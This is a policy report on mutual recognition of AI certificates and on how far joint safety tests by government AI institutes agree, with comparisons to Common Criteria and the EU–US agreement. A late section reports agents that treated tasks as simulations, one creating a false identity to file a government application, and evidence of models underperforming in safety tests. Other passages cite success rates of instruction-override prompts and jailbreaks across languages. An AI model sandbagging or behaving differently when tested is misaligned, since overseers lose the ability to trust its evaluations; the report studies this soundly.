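Since 2 August 2026 the Office has been able to demand access to the most advanced models, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The 36 people make up its evaluation unit, which seems small for the job. The Office can use what it finds to enforce the Act, but it doesn't give developers that satisfy it a certificate to show to another government.

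Developers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice. The European Parliament notes that the Commission presents the code as comparable to harmonised standards, although the code gives no presumption of compliance. By October the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write standards for these models.

So the EU's certificates won't cover most of the systems that worry safety researchers most. A notified body might certify a face-recognition camera, but nobody certifies that a chatbot won't help someone make a nerve agent.

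### A certificate for the company

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. Private certification bodies audit organisations and certify those that pass. Certification is voluntary and doesn't by itself give anyone permission to sell anything. BSI's *AI governance and assurance webinar* (2026) describes the standard as a governance framework for the whole organisation, whereas EN 18286 focuses on the product.

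BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) compares ISO/IEC 42001 with Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires developers to have a quality management system. The ISO standard has no equivalent to Article 17's required strategy for complying with the Act. Article 17 also requires data management procedures, while the ISO standard offers controls for these that organisations can select. Developers must monitor each system after sale under Article 17, whereas the ISO standard evaluates the organisation's performance.

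BSI sells audits and training in this field, so it has some interest in showing that companies need more than one standard, but the comparison seems fair. Two companies with the same ISO certificate may have chosen different controls, so a regulator that accepted the certificate would need to ask what the auditor had examined.

A Japanese working group reached a similar view by discussing services in which people and AI work together. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Activity Report (Summary)* (2026) says the group identified six things an assessor might examine: the service, the machine, the people, the team they form, the organisation and the interaction between them. Some members thought ISO/IEC 42001 already covered the last four, which left the machine for another kind of certificate.

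Since 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set requirements for the certification bodies that audit AI management systems. National accreditation bodies decide whether a certification body meets such requirements, and a Japanese accreditation body had accredited two for this work by January 2026.

Accreditation bodies have long accepted each other's decisions on older management standards, such as ISO 9001 for quality, through an arrangement of the International Accreditation Forum. They can use the same kind of arrangement for ISO/IEC 42001, but they would be recognising only each other's judgements of whether an auditor is competent. A government could still refuse to give the audited company's certificate any weight.

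### What other countries have

Japan is still designing most of its system, and the certificates available now are mainly for management systems. The working group plans to combine certificates, such as one for a company's management and another for the AI system, into a single scheme. One slide shows possible grades from silver to diamond. The group warns that traditional conformity assessment may not keep up with AI, and it wants assessors to keep evaluating a service while it's in use. It also lists mutual recognition with other countries as a goal.

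Private certification is growing in the United Kingdom. In October, BSI launched schemes for high-risk biometrics, large language model performance and product risk management (Singal, 2026, *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*). The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models but doesn't certify them. When it began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, it said it wouldn't try to designate any system as safe.

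The United States has a similar division. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and a centre within the institute tests models. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the centre access to new models before and after release. The agreements didn't require a model to pass any test.

In 2022 Singapore launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can use to check their own AI systems against eleven principles, such as fairness and transparency. It sets no pass mark, so companies get a report and no pass or fail decision. A host country following the Canadian approach would have no decision to accept, although its regulator might find the report useful evidence.

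South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. It asks companies that offer "high-impact" AI to try to have it verified or certified beforehand, but does not make this a condition of sale. Canada's federal AI bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended, so it created no certificate.

China is the main exception to this preference for voluntary schemes. Since 2023, companies have had to undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many kinds of generative AI to the public. In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued detailed requirements for this assessment. A model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer.

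The 95% figure happens to match country A's rule in the invented example. But the Chinese questions are largely about political and discriminatory content, so another government would learn very little about weapons risks from a pass.

| Scheme | What the assessor examines | Who assesses | Against what | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most high-risk uses | AI system and the developer's quality management | The developer | AI Act | Compulsory from 2 December 2027 |
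| EU, biometrics | The same | Usually a notified body, or the developer if it follows harmonised standards | AI Act | Compulsory from 2 December 2027 |
| EU, AI in regulated products | The product, including its AI | Depends on the product | AI Act and product law | Compulsory from 2 August 2028 |
| EU, general-purpose models | Model and the developer's safety measures | AI Office | AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026, no certificate |
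| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Private certification body | International standard | None by itself |
| UK, BSI schemes | Biometrics, language models, product risk management | BSI | BSI's schemes | Voluntary |
| UK and US government testing | Advanced models | Government institutes | Their own tests | No certificate |
| Japan | Mainly management systems, with a wider scheme planned | Accredited private bodies | ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary |
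| Singapore, AI Verify | AI system and company processes | Mainly the company | Eleven principles | Voluntary, no pass mark |
| South Korea | "High-impact" AI | Verification or certification bodies | AI Basic Act | Encouraged |
| China | Generative AI services for the public | The company or an assessor it hires, then the authorities | National security requirements | Needed before many public launches |
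| Canada | No federal AI certificate | None | None | None |

### One face-recognition system, two sets of rules

A British mark and the EU's rules can treat the same system quite differently. Corsight, a face-recognition company, has earned a voluntary trust mark from BSI, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight facial intelligence earns AI trust mark from independent UK standards body*. BSI tested the system on controlled datasets, checked it for bias, and reviewed how it handled poor-quality data and how the company managed it over time. Corsight also has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

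Suppose a European airport wants to use the system to identify people at a distance. From December 2027 a newly designed system will need an assessment under the AI Act. BSI's earlier results on accuracy and bias would be useful evidence, but the assessor would also have to examine areas such as logging, human oversight and the developer's plans for monitoring the system after sale. If BSI completes its approval under the Act, it could end up assessing the same software again under different rules.

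The EU's AI Act bans police from scanning faces in public squares in real time, apart from narrow exceptions. A British police force might buy a system that does this partly because it has the trust mark, but better test results wouldn't make this use legal in the EU. Under an AI version of the Canadian rule, the host would have to accept the system's certificate, so it would need a way to keep its ban. Canada does something similar by requiring workers to follow the host's laws after they get a licence. An AI agreement would probably have to separate approval of a system from permission to use it in a particular way.

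### Letting foreign assessors apply EU rules

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets an assessor from a country outside the EU do a notified body's work if that country has an agreement with the EU. The assessor must meet the same requirements as a European one or, in the text on ai-act-law.eu, "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

Under an agreement of this kind, the EU recognises the assessor, but the AI system must still meet EU rules. If Canada made such an agreement, a laboratory in Toronto could certify a Canadian company's face-recognition system for sale in Europe, which might save the company money and let it keep sensitive technical details in Canada. The laboratory would test the system against the AI Act, and the EU would have no duty to accept certificates the laboratory issued under some future Canadian standard.

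Under an arrangement like Article 39, country A's laboratory in the invented example would test the model against country B's stricter rule and fail it. Article 39 requires much less of the host than the Canadian rule does, because the host has to trust foreign testers but not a foreign government's view of how much safety is enough.

Canada has no federal AI certificate, but it could also reach such an agreement without passing an AI law, because it would be offering competent assessors. Article 39 could therefore leave Canada with no influence over the standard its own laboratories apply.

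The EU seems to want mutual recognition agreements for AI. *Recital 127*, part of the AI Act's explanatory introduction, says the European Commission should "actively explore" international instruments and in particular pursue such agreements. A recital doesn't oblige the Commission to conclude any, and none seems to be in force for AI.

Canada may be one of the closer candidates for mutual recognition, though it isn't very close. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting* (2025), from the EU–Canada council on digital policy, proposes "exploratory talks towards the potential future mutual recognition" of assessments for AI and cybersecurity products. The talks could use an existing protocol to CETA, the EU–Canada trade agreement, under which the two sides accept some of each other's assessment results. Global Affairs Canada (2026) reports that in March 2026 the committee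 that oversees CETA pointed to opportunities for closer cooperation under that protocol.

A separate EU-Canada digital trade agreement could come sooner. In June, a Commission official thought the talks might finish by autumn (Kroet, 2026, *EU-Canada digital trade agreement could be finalized in autumn, official says*). But they cover data flows and electronic transactions, so they probably won't make either side accept the other's AI certificates.

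### Switzerland's agreement leaves AI out

Switzerland has a recognition agreement with the EU that covers 20 product sectors, including lifts, medical devices and electrical equipment, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). A Swiss assessor can approve a product once for both markets. But the agreement doesn't cover the new requirements for high-risk AI, so manufacturers will have to meet them separately, according to Mondaq's *Artificial intelligence an update*.

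A Swiss body can assess a Swiss lift against the ordinary lift requirements for the Swiss and EU markets. If the lift's emergency brake relies on AI, the manufacturer will also need to show from August 2028 that the AI complies with EU law. If that requires a notified body, the manufacturer may need a second assessor in the EU.

On 2 March 2026 the EU and Switzerland signed a package that updates the agreement, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026), but the package still awaits ratification. Under the new terms, Swiss law would have to achieve the same result as the EU laws incorporated in the agreement. The Swiss government has considered adopting rules like the AI Act's, which it thought could help Swiss products reach the EU market but would bring a high level of regulation at home.

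That would be close to harmonisation. Canadian provinces can keep their own standards, whereas the EU asks Switzerland to match its rules first. This protects EU consumers but leaves a smaller country little room to choose a different level of safety.

Acceptance is much simpler within the EU. A certificate from a Dutch-approved notified body will count in Germany because both countries apply the AI Act. Germany must trust Dutch supervision of the assessor, but it doesn't have to accept a different standard.

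The 2026 amendment allows limited recognition between the EU's own laws. The Commission can waive particular AI Act requirements for a product if another EU law already gives equal or better protection and overall protection doesn't fall. This is much stricter than the federal Canadian test for "comparable" rules, which ignores how demanding each rule is. The EU test might be a useful model for AI agreements, since a host could accept a stricter foreign rule without having to accept a weaker one.

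### Cooperation without a duty to accept

Governments can cooperate on AI safety without recognising each other's certificates. Ten members, including the US, the UK, Japan, Canada and the EU, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They share research and run joint tests, but the network doesn't issue certificates, and the Canadian institute would be free to ignore a British finding that a model was satisfactory. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work better.

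Some of the institutes aren't regulators, so they couldn't make such a promise. A Canadian nursing college can accept Manitoba's licence because provincial law lets it license nurses. An institute that can't forbid the sale of a model has no approval to give. The EU's AI Office is unusual in the network because it can enforce a law.

Bilateral memoranda are similar. The UK and US agreed in April 2024 to work together on testing advanced models, and the EU and Canada share information about AI standards and supervised trials under a memorandum. The December 2025 statement also calls for closer contact between the Canadian institute and the AI Office. These steps may build the trust that recognition needs, and they require little of governments, but a developer can't use a memorandum to avoid a second test.

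Governments have also mapped their frameworks onto each other. In 2023 the US and Singapore published a "crosswalk" showing where the American risk management framework and Singapore's AI Verify overlap. Japan and the US did the same for Japan's business guidelines in 2024. A company that has documented its risks for one framework can see what it might reuse for the other.

These crosswalks resemble the comparisons that Canadian regulators made under the 1995 agreement, but even a perfect match does not oblige anyone to accept the other's certificates. A match can also hide important differences, since two frameworks might both require "testing for dangerous capabilities" but let developers choose the tests.

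A common way of designing certificates might help more. *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, describes a draft international framework for people who develop conformity assessment schemes for AI. DIN took comments on the draft until 3 November. If schemes described their scope and methods in the same way, a host regulator could at least tell whether a foreign certificate covered the model, the product or only the company's paperwork. The framework wouldn't set a safety level or make any government accept a certificate.

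## Would testers in two countries reach the same result on the same AI model?

A government that accepts a foreign certificate assumes that the foreign regulator's finding means roughly the same as its own regulator's would. The assumption is fairly safe for skilled trades, because most provinces give the same multiple-choice exam. Since 2024, the government institutes in the AI testing network have checked whether it holds for AI by running the same tests on the same models. Their scores have sometimes differed enough to turn a pass into a fail, mostly because the institutes set up the tests differently.

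### Four rounds of joint tests

In late 2024 the US, the UK and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model that anyone can download (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three showed the model eight worked examples and told it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples, but the model scored 96.4% in the US test and 89.9% in Singapore's.

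The institutes compared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how much they let the model write. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. The UK's was 94.8%, so with a pass mark of 95%, the three institutes would still have reached different results.

They also gave the model SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. This time each institute wrote its own instructions. The UK scored the model at 73.3 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and the US at 82.7. The US had asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its prompt. Its score was closer to the model's best performance, while the UK's showed how the model did with basic instructions, so the gap did not mean that anyone had made a mistake.

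The second round, in February 2025, covered ten languages and two more downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the main tests, and other institutes graded answers in languages their staff knew, so this round mostly tested the effects of language and grading.

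The third round tested agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The network published it in July 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025). *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the round's two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. In the hacking strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two models on 119 puzzles. They agreed on a common baseline and then changed one setting at a time.

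Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes a later exercise whose results are the most relevant to mutual recognition. Singapore and South Korea each ran the same three models ten times on each of 11 routine jobs, such as handling a refund or setting up accounts for a new employee. An AI judge checked every run against a list of conditions, for example that the agent hadn't put a password in an email.

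| Model | Runs that met every safety condition, Singapore | Same, Korea | Safety conditions met, Singapore | Same, Korea | Conditions that never came into play, Singapore | Same, Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56.9% | 34.5% | 84.1% | 79.4% | 4.5% | 16.4% |
| B | 35.5% | 13.5% | 69.5% | 59.5% | 12.1% | 18.3% |
| C | 14.4% | 2.9% | 63.5% | 59.6% | 26.0% | 82.0% |

Testers in both countries found that Model A was fully safe most often and Model C least often. But if a certificate required half of all runs to be fully safe, Model A would pass in Singapore and fail in Korea. The gap was wider when a run also had to complete the job correctly, with Model A scoring 39.4% in Singapore and 8.2% in Korea.

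The institutes blamed the gap on differences in the set-up and in the scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its steps. Grading probably explains less of the gap, because the AI judge disagreed with human checkers about safety 18% of the time in each country's sample of runs.

### Prompts and tools

The third round gives a better idea of which settings matter. Changing the agents' instructions lowered one model's success rate on the easier set of hacking puzzles from 67.5% to 62.0%, but Seah and colleagues found no significant effect from such changes across all the data. Removing a tool also had little effect. When the agents lost their tool for running Python programs, they often ran Python from the command line instead.

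Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, greatly affected one model's scores but barely changed the other's. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 cut the first model's average score on the easier puzzles by 39%. The report's closing summary names the other model as the one affected, apparently by mistake. A regulator therefore couldn't apply a standard correction to a foreign result obtained at a different temperature.

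Faults in the test itself can also lower a score. One puzzle's instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the testing environment, such as missing files or a lost connection, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. Such faults are worrying in a test of dangerous abilities because they can make a model look safer than it is.

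### One pass mark, two verdicts

The number of attempts matters because models don't behave the same way every time. In the third round, one model solved 45 of the 79 easier puzzles on some of its ten attempts but not others, and the other model did so with 39. A tester who counts a puzzle as solved after a single success will rate the same model as much more capable than a tester who averages the attempts.

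That could affect a certificate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that countries A and B both require a model to refuse at least 95 of the same 100 dangerous requests. The model always refuses 93 of them, always answers one, and answers each of the other six about one time in five.

Country A makes each request once. The model is certain to fail one request and should fail about one of the six unreliable ones (6 × 0.2 = 1.2), so it scores about 98 and passes.

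Country B makes each request ten times and counts it as refused only if the model refuses every time. The model has a 0.8^10, or about 11%, chance of refusing an unreliable request all ten times, so about five of the six will fail. With the certain failure, the model scores 94 and fails. If both countries repeated the whole test many times, A would pass the model almost every time and B would fail it about 87% of the time.

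Both countries have done the test properly, but country A's score measures what someone can get by asking once, while country B's measures what they can get by asking repeatedly. B's method seems better for requests about nerve agents, since a criminal can ask again.

Two countries that use identical methods can also reach different verdicts by chance. Suppose a model refuses 96% of all dangerous requests, the pass mark is 95%, and each country draws its own random sample of 100 requests and asks each one once. Each country has about a 79% chance of passing the model, so the two will disagree about one time in three (2 × 0.79 × 0.21). With 1,000 requests each, they will still disagree about one time in eleven.

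### Language and local law

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the second round. On average, safeguards in other languages were slightly weaker than in English, but some of the gaps were large. Prompts that tried to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. A Japanese regulator that relied on an English-language test of the first model would have badly underestimated how often these prompts succeed in Japanese.

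Translation can also change what a test measures. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds innocent. Telugu answers were sometimes so garbled that graders could mark them safe, even though the model hadn't refused.

Some requests are harmful only in certain countries. One group of prompts tried to get the models to violate copyright. The Canadian team pointed out that T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model could legally reproduce it there. A foreign test that marked the model down for this would be reporting a breach of another country's law.

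### Who grades the answers

Testers often use another AI model to grade answers because people can't read them all. Japan's team compared an AI judge with human graders on 400 answers that one model had given to Japanese prompts. The judge rated 41 answers unacceptable, and the humans rated 81 unacceptable, including the same 41. The model would therefore score about 90% with the judge and 80% with the humans. Across the whole exercise, the judge most often went wrong on answers that opened with a warning and then supplied harmful content.

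Human graders also disagree with each other. One model gave similar answers in French and English when asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright protection. The French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to help someone do it, but the English grader didn't.

Agents are harder to grade than chatbots because a judge must follow a long series of actions. In the third round, AI judges disagreed with humans on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Judges tended to be too lenient. For instance, some judges passed an agent that began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, because it hadn't finished the task.

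The choice of AI judge sometimes makes little difference. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) compares judges on 9,450 responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Changing the judge moved the jailbreaks' measured success rate by less than four percentage points. But for one model the rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, so a country that tolerated a rate of 8% would pass that model with one judge and fail it with the other.

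AI judges are also less dependable outside English. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) finds that the choice of judge and its instructions mattered in other languages but hardly at all in English. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which an AI judge had very low agreement with people on Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi.

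Simple agreement rates can make judges look more accurate than they are. If 95 of 100 answers are safe, a judge that approves everything will agree with a perfect grader 95% of the time and miss every unsafe answer. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns about this effect and concludes that different AI models don't share a common definition of safety. A host regulator should therefore want to know how many unsafe answers the home regulator's judge missed.

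### Where the line falls

Countries also choose different thresholds. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, mentions that countries' differing tolerance for risk has affected joint testing. Two countries with the same percentage threshold can still disagree if they count different things.

In the Singapore and Korea exercise, Model A met 84.1% of individual safety conditions in Singapore and 79.4% in Korea, a gap of about five points. The gap was 22 points when testers counted only runs that met every condition, because failing one condition fails the whole run. A pass mark of 75% of conditions would pass the model in both countries, while one of 80% would pass it only in Singapore.

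A host country can rely on a foreign result more safely when the score is far from the host's own threshold. If a model refuses 99.9% of requests in one laboratory and the host requires 95%, ordinary differences in method probably won't change the verdict, but they easily could if the model scored 95.5%.

### Whether both testers have the same model

Anyone can download most of the models used in the first three rounds, which made it easier to test the same thing. But NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), the network's first guidance document, warns that companies can run the same underlying model in ways that materially change what it can do. One company might compress the model to save money, or limit how much text it can process at once.

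Many of the strongest models are available only through their developers, who might give the home institute more access than the host institute. Suppose country A's institute tests a version with its safeguards switched off and finds that it can explain how to make a weapon. Country B's institute tests the public version, which refuses to discuss the subject. Both findings are correct, but A measured the model's capabilities and B measured how well its safeguards work. NAAIMES tells evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on.

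### How quickly a result goes out of date

An electrician's skills change slowly, so last year's certificate is still informative. But ITU notes that AI models now update weekly and that annual certificates quickly become outdated. An update may well improve safety, but the regulator that tested the old version can't know that without testing the new one.

New tools can make a result obsolete even if the model stays the same. A chatbot that safely answers questions about bank fraud might still act unsafely with access to a bank account. In the third round, the agents' best safety scores were lower than the worst category score in the second round, where models only answered questions. The two rounds used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

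Singapore and Korea tested the same models on the same tasks and got very different scores because their scaffolding and set-up differed. A hospital that puts a certified model into its own software also changes the set-up, so the model may perform differently there than it did in certification. The network agrees that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but it lists how to do so as an open question in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

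Better models can also expose risks that an older test missed. Agents that accepted harmful tasks in Farsi often failed to finish them because they couldn't operate the translated tools, so a good score may only reflect the model's incompetence. The Canadian team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

A certificate that covered one model version, one set of tools and one use could still be reliable, but it would lapse whenever any of these changed. A developer that updates its model weekly would need a new certificate every week, or regulators would have to decide which changes were too small to require one.

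### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model may also behave differently in a test than it does with real users. In the third round, some agents treated their tasks as simulations. One created a false identity and used it to submit a government application, then advised the user to run such simulations responsibly. In the English tasks, the graders counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. Unrealistic tools were part of the cause.

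Since then, evidence has emerged that some models underperform in safety tests, according to the 2026 International AI Safety Report as summarised in the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). NAAIMES adds that signs of a test can affect a model even when it doesn't mention them. Reading the model's written reasoning therefore isn't enough to rule the problem out.

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, two laboratories could disagree because one runs more realistic tests than the other. They could also agree on the wrong answer, if the model behaves well in both laboratories and badly outside. Repeating the test in a second country wouldn't catch that, so accepting the first country's result would be little worse than re-testing, but neither would protect the public.

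Singapore and Korea used realistic email addresses and web domains to make their tests more convincing, and found that this improved reliability. They also used another AI model to play the customer, but it sometimes made up details that misled the agent.

### Can common methods close the gap?

Common methods help. On the maths problems, shared debugging cut the largest gap between institutes from 6.5 points to 1.6. Before the hacking tests in the second round, the institutes agreed on the same prompts, which saved them time reviewing the results. But agreeing on the tasks and grading criteria isn't enough, because Singapore and Korea did both and their results still differed by 22 points.

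The institutes have also begun to write down common methods. In February 2026 the network listed points of consensus, including that evaluators should estimate uncertainty, consider different languages, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test. The American centre, CAISI (2026), called this consensus "preliminary".

The guidance document followed in July. It advises evaluators to test each item several times, keep full logs, check AI judges against human judges, and record the exact model version and settings. It also advises them to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and report results on another, because tuning on the reported questions inflates the score.

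But two institutes could follow the guidance and still get different results. Under it, scoring should always be the same, but prompts may differ when the aim is to find a model's best performance, which would allow the kind of gap seen on the reading test. The guidance also excludes refusal tests, most of the special problems of testing agents, and the interpretation of results. An AI safety certificate would probably depend on all three. After meeting in Seoul, the network planned to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

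Secrecy limits how far the host can check the home regulator's work. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should report enough for others to understand and trust their results, with an exception for sensitive material such as test questions about chemical and biological weapons. The exception is reasonable, but it means a host may have to accept the most important results without checking them.

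Proficiency testing could give the host some grounds for that trust. In other fields, an organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories, such as water containing a known amount of lead, and compares their results. Accreditation bodies can use the results to judge whether a laboratory is competent. For AI, an organiser could give every laboratory the same fixed version of a model to test. It could also send them the same transcripts to grade, which would show whether a disagreement came from running the test or from grading it.

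The joint exercises came close to this, but the institutes were trying to learn about methods, and no exercise set a standard that a laboratory had to meet. AI also lacks an equivalent of the known amount of lead. Kuch and Kirmes, of Germany's national accreditation body, write in *AI Certification* that the general rules for testing and certifying products can already handle AI. They say AI still needs agreement on what to measure, such as how to define a "robust" model, along with standard test methods and possibly reference datasets. Until those exist, a proficiency test can show that laboratories agree with each other, but not that their results are correct.

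Reporting the uncertainty in test results would help a host spot those too close to the pass mark to be conclusive. If a model refuses 96 of 100 requests, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true refusal rate runs from about 90% to 98%. The host could reasonably ask for a larger test before accepting that the model meets a required refusal rate of 95%.

These intervals usually cover only random variation within one laboratory. On the reading test, the UK reported an uncertainty of 0.4 points and the US one of 0.3, yet their scores were 9.4 points apart. A host that relied on either interval alone would have been far too confident about what another laboratory would find. Proficiency tests could measure how much laboratories typically differ, and regulators could add that amount to the reported uncertainty.

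## How has recognition between countries worked for other certified products?

Regulators of computer security, medicines and aircraft have long had to decide whether to trust test results from abroad. They have found ways to rely on each other's inspectors, but have seldom gone as far as the Canadian provinces.

In the OECD working paper *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016) count more than 130 recognition agreements worldwide. Most follow the same pattern as Article 39 of the EU's AI Act, with a laboratory in the exporting country testing products against the importing country's rules. Correia de Brito and colleagues find only two cases in which countries accept each other's rules, the EU's internal market and the Trans-Tasman arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Both rest on unusually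 close economic ties and on shared institutions with political backing.

### Security certificates for IT products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. Government buyers can't examine every product themselves, so they rely on certificates. Patel (2026) explains in *SoK*, from experience in an American testing laboratory, that the company that makes the product first writes a document listing the security features it claims. The company then chooses and pays a laboratory to test the product against that document. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

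Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), when one member certifies a product, the other members accept the certificate without repeating the evaluation. This gives the holder less than the Canadian rule does. According to the CCRA's (2012) vision statement, recognition means only accepting that another member's certification body followed the standard. A certificate may not be enough for a particular use, and a country can apply other requirements or laws. A Canadian ministry can therefore accept that a German firewall passed its evaluation and still refuse to buy it.

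Five countries, including Canada and the US, started the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) in 1998. Before a new country can issue certificates that the others recognise, experts from existing members watch its certification body handle real evaluations, and they check again later. A country can also join only to accept other members' certificates, as Bangladesh and Ethiopia did. CCRA's *News and Events* reports 36 participants by August 2025, and in March 2023 only 18 national schemes were issuing certificates. Accepting-only membership might suit AI, where many governments will want to use certificates long before they have their own laboratories.

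### Why members lowered the limit

Common Criteria's seven assurance levels measure how thoroughly a laboratory examined a product, so a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more secure product. Members originally recognised certificates up to level 4, which caused two problems.

Each company wrote its own list of claims, so two firewalls could both reach level 4 after laboratories tested quite different features. Higher levels also require evaluators to study more of a product's internal design, so the result depends more on their skill. A host country could easily accept a level 4 certificate that its own laboratory wouldn't have granted.

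In 2012 the members agreed to rely more on shared lists of requirements, called collaborative protection profiles. Governments, manufacturers and laboratories would write one for each type of product, such as disk encryption, so that every manufacturer faced the same tests. A profile could go up to level 4 if its writers showed that different national schemes could reproduce the evaluation. For products without a shared profile, recognition would stop at level 2. All the members supported shared profiles, but two objected to the level 2 limit (CCRA, 2012). The members put both changes into a revised arrangement in 2014.

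Other countries may recognise a product at a much lower level than the one it was tested at. CCRA's *Certified Products* lists a Dutch certificate from September 2023 for a data diode, a device that lets data flow in only one direction. The laboratory examined it at level 7, the highest, but the entry shows no shared profile, so the other members have to treat it as level 2 for recognition. A buyer in Ottawa can still read the published certification report and decide to trust the evaluation beyond level 2.

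This seems a sensible compromise. Members must still recognise certificates where they can check that evaluations are comparable, and each host decides whether to recognise the rest. The 2012 statement also let smaller groups recognise higher levels among themselves, much as British Columbia and Alberta went further than the other provinces in 2006.

### Where Common Criteria has struggled

Members were slow to write the shared profiles. A year after the decision, in the blog post *One year after the Vision Statement* (2013), Helmut Kurth of the testing company atsec counted 119 protection profiles on the official website, none of them shared. Kurth had spent 18 months helping to write a profile for operating systems. The participants agreed fairly easily on what an operating system should do, but agreeing on how to evaluate it was "hard to impossible". One national scheme at first objected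 to evaluators reading the source code of an open-source product, because this would make evaluations less comparable.

Kurth was too pessimistic about whether shared profiles would appear. By 2018 members had published them for network devices, firewalls and disk encryption, and documents for biometrics followed in June 2020. But when Singapore and South Korea tested AI agents, they had a difficulty close to the one Kurth described.

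A certificate also doesn't guarantee access to the most valuable markets. The American scheme, run by the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), keeps its own list of approved products, which buyers for US national security systems rely on. Sweden's certification body, CSEC, warns companies in *Scheme Note 21* (2019) that its certificate doesn't automatically put a product on this list. NIAP makes that decision, and CSEC has no influence over it. NIAP may also do extra reviews, so a manufacturer that followed every Swedish rule could still have to revise its evaluation.

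*How Do Organizations Seek Cyber Assurance?* (2022) reports a survey in which 45.9% of participants thought the countries where their products were sold lacked mutual recognition of Common Criteria certificates. One participant complained about how long certificates last, which was two years on the American list and five in Canada. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show how often countries rejected certificates.

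The certificate itself may also be of limited value. Patel stresses that it covers one version of a product in one configuration, and not the next software update. The manufacturer decides which parts of the product to include, so the evaluation may leave out the most popular features. The manufacturer also pays the laboratory, which gives the laboratory some reason to be lenient.

Researchers have found serious flaws in products with high assurance levels. One flaw, ROCA, let attackers work out secret keys generated on Infineon security chips. In 2017 it led Estonia to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 national identity cards, which used a chip that Germany's certification body had approved. Patel doesn't estimate how common such failures are. A second evaluation might well have missed the flaw too, so ROCA is better evidence against trusting certificates too much than against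 recognising foreign ones.

Britain stopped issuing certificates in 2019. Its cyber security centre thought that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant, and it saw little demand from British buyers and developers. New Zealand gave up its issuing role in 2021. Both countries still accept other members' certificates, so they benefit from the arrangement with little effort, but fewer members are left to issue certificates.

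The EU built its single scheme for Common Criteria certificates on an older agreement under which European countries recognised each other's certificates. Since March 2026 this scheme has replaced the national schemes within the EU. Those schemes may no longer issue new Common Criteria certificates, according to atsec's *One year of EUCC*.

### The EU–US agreement of 1998

The EU and the United States tried to cover many more products at once. They signed a mutual recognition agreement in London on 18 May 1998 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition Between the European Community and the United States* (1998) covers six sectors: telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device's signals interfere with other devices), electrical safety, recreational boats, medicine manufacturing and medical devices.

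Under the mutual recognition agreement between the United States and the European Union, a laboratory in Boston could test a radio against European rules, and one in Munich could test against American rules. The preamble to *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement* requires a foreign assessment to give as much assurance as the importing side's own procedures. For medicines, each side was to accept the other's factory inspection reports. For medical devices, the agreement covered inspection reports on manufacturers' quality systems and certain evaluations of the devices themselves (Federal Register, 1998).

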